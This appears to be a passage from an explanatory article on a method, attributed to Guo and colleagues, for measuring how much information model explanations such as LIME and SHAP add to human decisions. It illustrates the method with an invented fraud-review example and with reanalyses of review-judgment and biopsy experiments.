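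Their method begins by defining the actions available, the unknown state of the world and a payoff for each combination of the two. For a fraud analyst, the actions might be to approve or reject, the state is whether the payment is fraudulent, and the payoff could come from percent dollar regret. The method then calculates how well an ideal decision-maker would do with a given set of information. This imaginary agent knows exactly how often each state goes with each piece of information and always takes the action with the highest expected payoff. If $V$ is the information, $a$ the action, $s$ the state and $u$ the payoff, the result is

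$$R_V=\mathbb{E}_{V}\Bigl[\max_a\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,s)\mid V\bigr]\Bigr].$$

An agent that makes full use of its information gains nothing from an attribution if it already has the payment's features and the model's score. The attribution is calculated from those two things and the model, which is the same for every payment, so it can't contain anything new about the payment. If an attribution helps people, it must be because they don't make full use of the information they have.

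In an invented example of the calculation, 20 of 100 payments are fraudulent. The billing and shipping addresses differ in 20 payments, 16 of them fraudulent, and match in the other 80, 4 of them fraudulent. No other feature helps predict fraud. The analysts notice half of the mismatches and reject those 10 payments, of which 8 are fraudulent and 2 are honest. They approve everything else. The payoff is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one.

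| Information available to the ideal agent | Best average payoff |
|---|---|
| Only the overall fraud rate | 0.80 |
| The analysts' own decisions | 0.86 |
| Their decisions and an attribution that always ranks the payment amount first | 0.86 |
| Their decisions and an attribution that ranks the addresses first whenever they differ | 0.92 |
| All the features | 0.92 |

The features can contribute at most 0.12 to these decisions, the gap between 0.80 and 0.92. If that gap were close to zero, no explanation could help much. The analysts already capture half of the gap, so an explanation can add at most 0.06.

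Suppose the analysts' average payoff stays at 0.86 whichever attribution they see. An ordinary experiment would show that neither attribution helped, but the table shows that they failed for different reasons. The attribution that always highlights the amount contains no information the analysts could use. The one that highlights address mismatches contains all the information they were missing, so training or a clearer display might help. If that attribution raised their payoff to 0.89, its behavioural value would be 0.03, half the maximum possible.

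### What the calculation finds in real experiments

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The values below are gains in accuracy over people who saw no explanation.

| Explanation | Gain in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| LIME heatmap | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Similar reviews | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Heatmap of random words | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |

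This is one of the clearer positive results for attributions. People were poor at detecting fake reviews on their own, and the calculation showed that the LIME heatmaps and the similar reviews contained useful information that their judgments missed. Yet highlighting random words produced about 70 percent of LIME's gain. Random highlighting contains no information about the review, so it may have helped by making people read more carefully. The intervals for the two heatmaps overlap considerably, and at most a small part of LIME's benefit seems to come from which words it chose.

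The same researchers reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether product reviews were positive. Most explanations added almost no information beyond what people's own decisions already captured, and changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.02 to a gain of 0.01. The calculation needs only the explanations and a sample of people working without them, so researchers could have used it to predict this result before recruiting anyone to test the explanations.

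They also apply the method to the decision whether to perform a biopsy, using chest X-rays and patient records. The X-rays and records contained substantial information that was not reflected in the doctors' decisions, but LIME and SHAP explanations contained little of it on their own. Examples of similar patients were more informative than either, though still far less so than the full records. The doctors' decisions were simulated from the text of radiology reports, so the analysis illustrates the method but does not show how explanations would affect decisions in a clinic.

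An explanation with a low value in this calculation contains little information by itself, but it may still help by prompting an operator to look again at the right part of a case. The random heatmaps show that a display can change decisions even when it contains no information. The calculation can show whether an explanation contains useful information, but a placebo condition is still needed to show whether that information produced the benefit.

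With detailed records or images, almost every case is unique, so a direct calculation would credit the ideal agent with perfect decisions because it had seen each case before. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases and checking the result on held-out data. Operators may also have information that is missing from the model's inputs, such as what a customer said on the phone. If adding their decisions to those inputs raises the ideal payoff, the limit calculated from the inputs alone is too low.

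The online merchant already has most of what this analysis needs, including the attributions, the outcomes and the decisions that analysts made without attributions. It would also have to put a price on analysts' time, because escalation brings regret to zero and the ideal agent would otherwise escalate every payment. The calculation could then show whether the six displayed features contained information that the analysts had missed, or whether the analysts spent ten seconds reading what they already knew.
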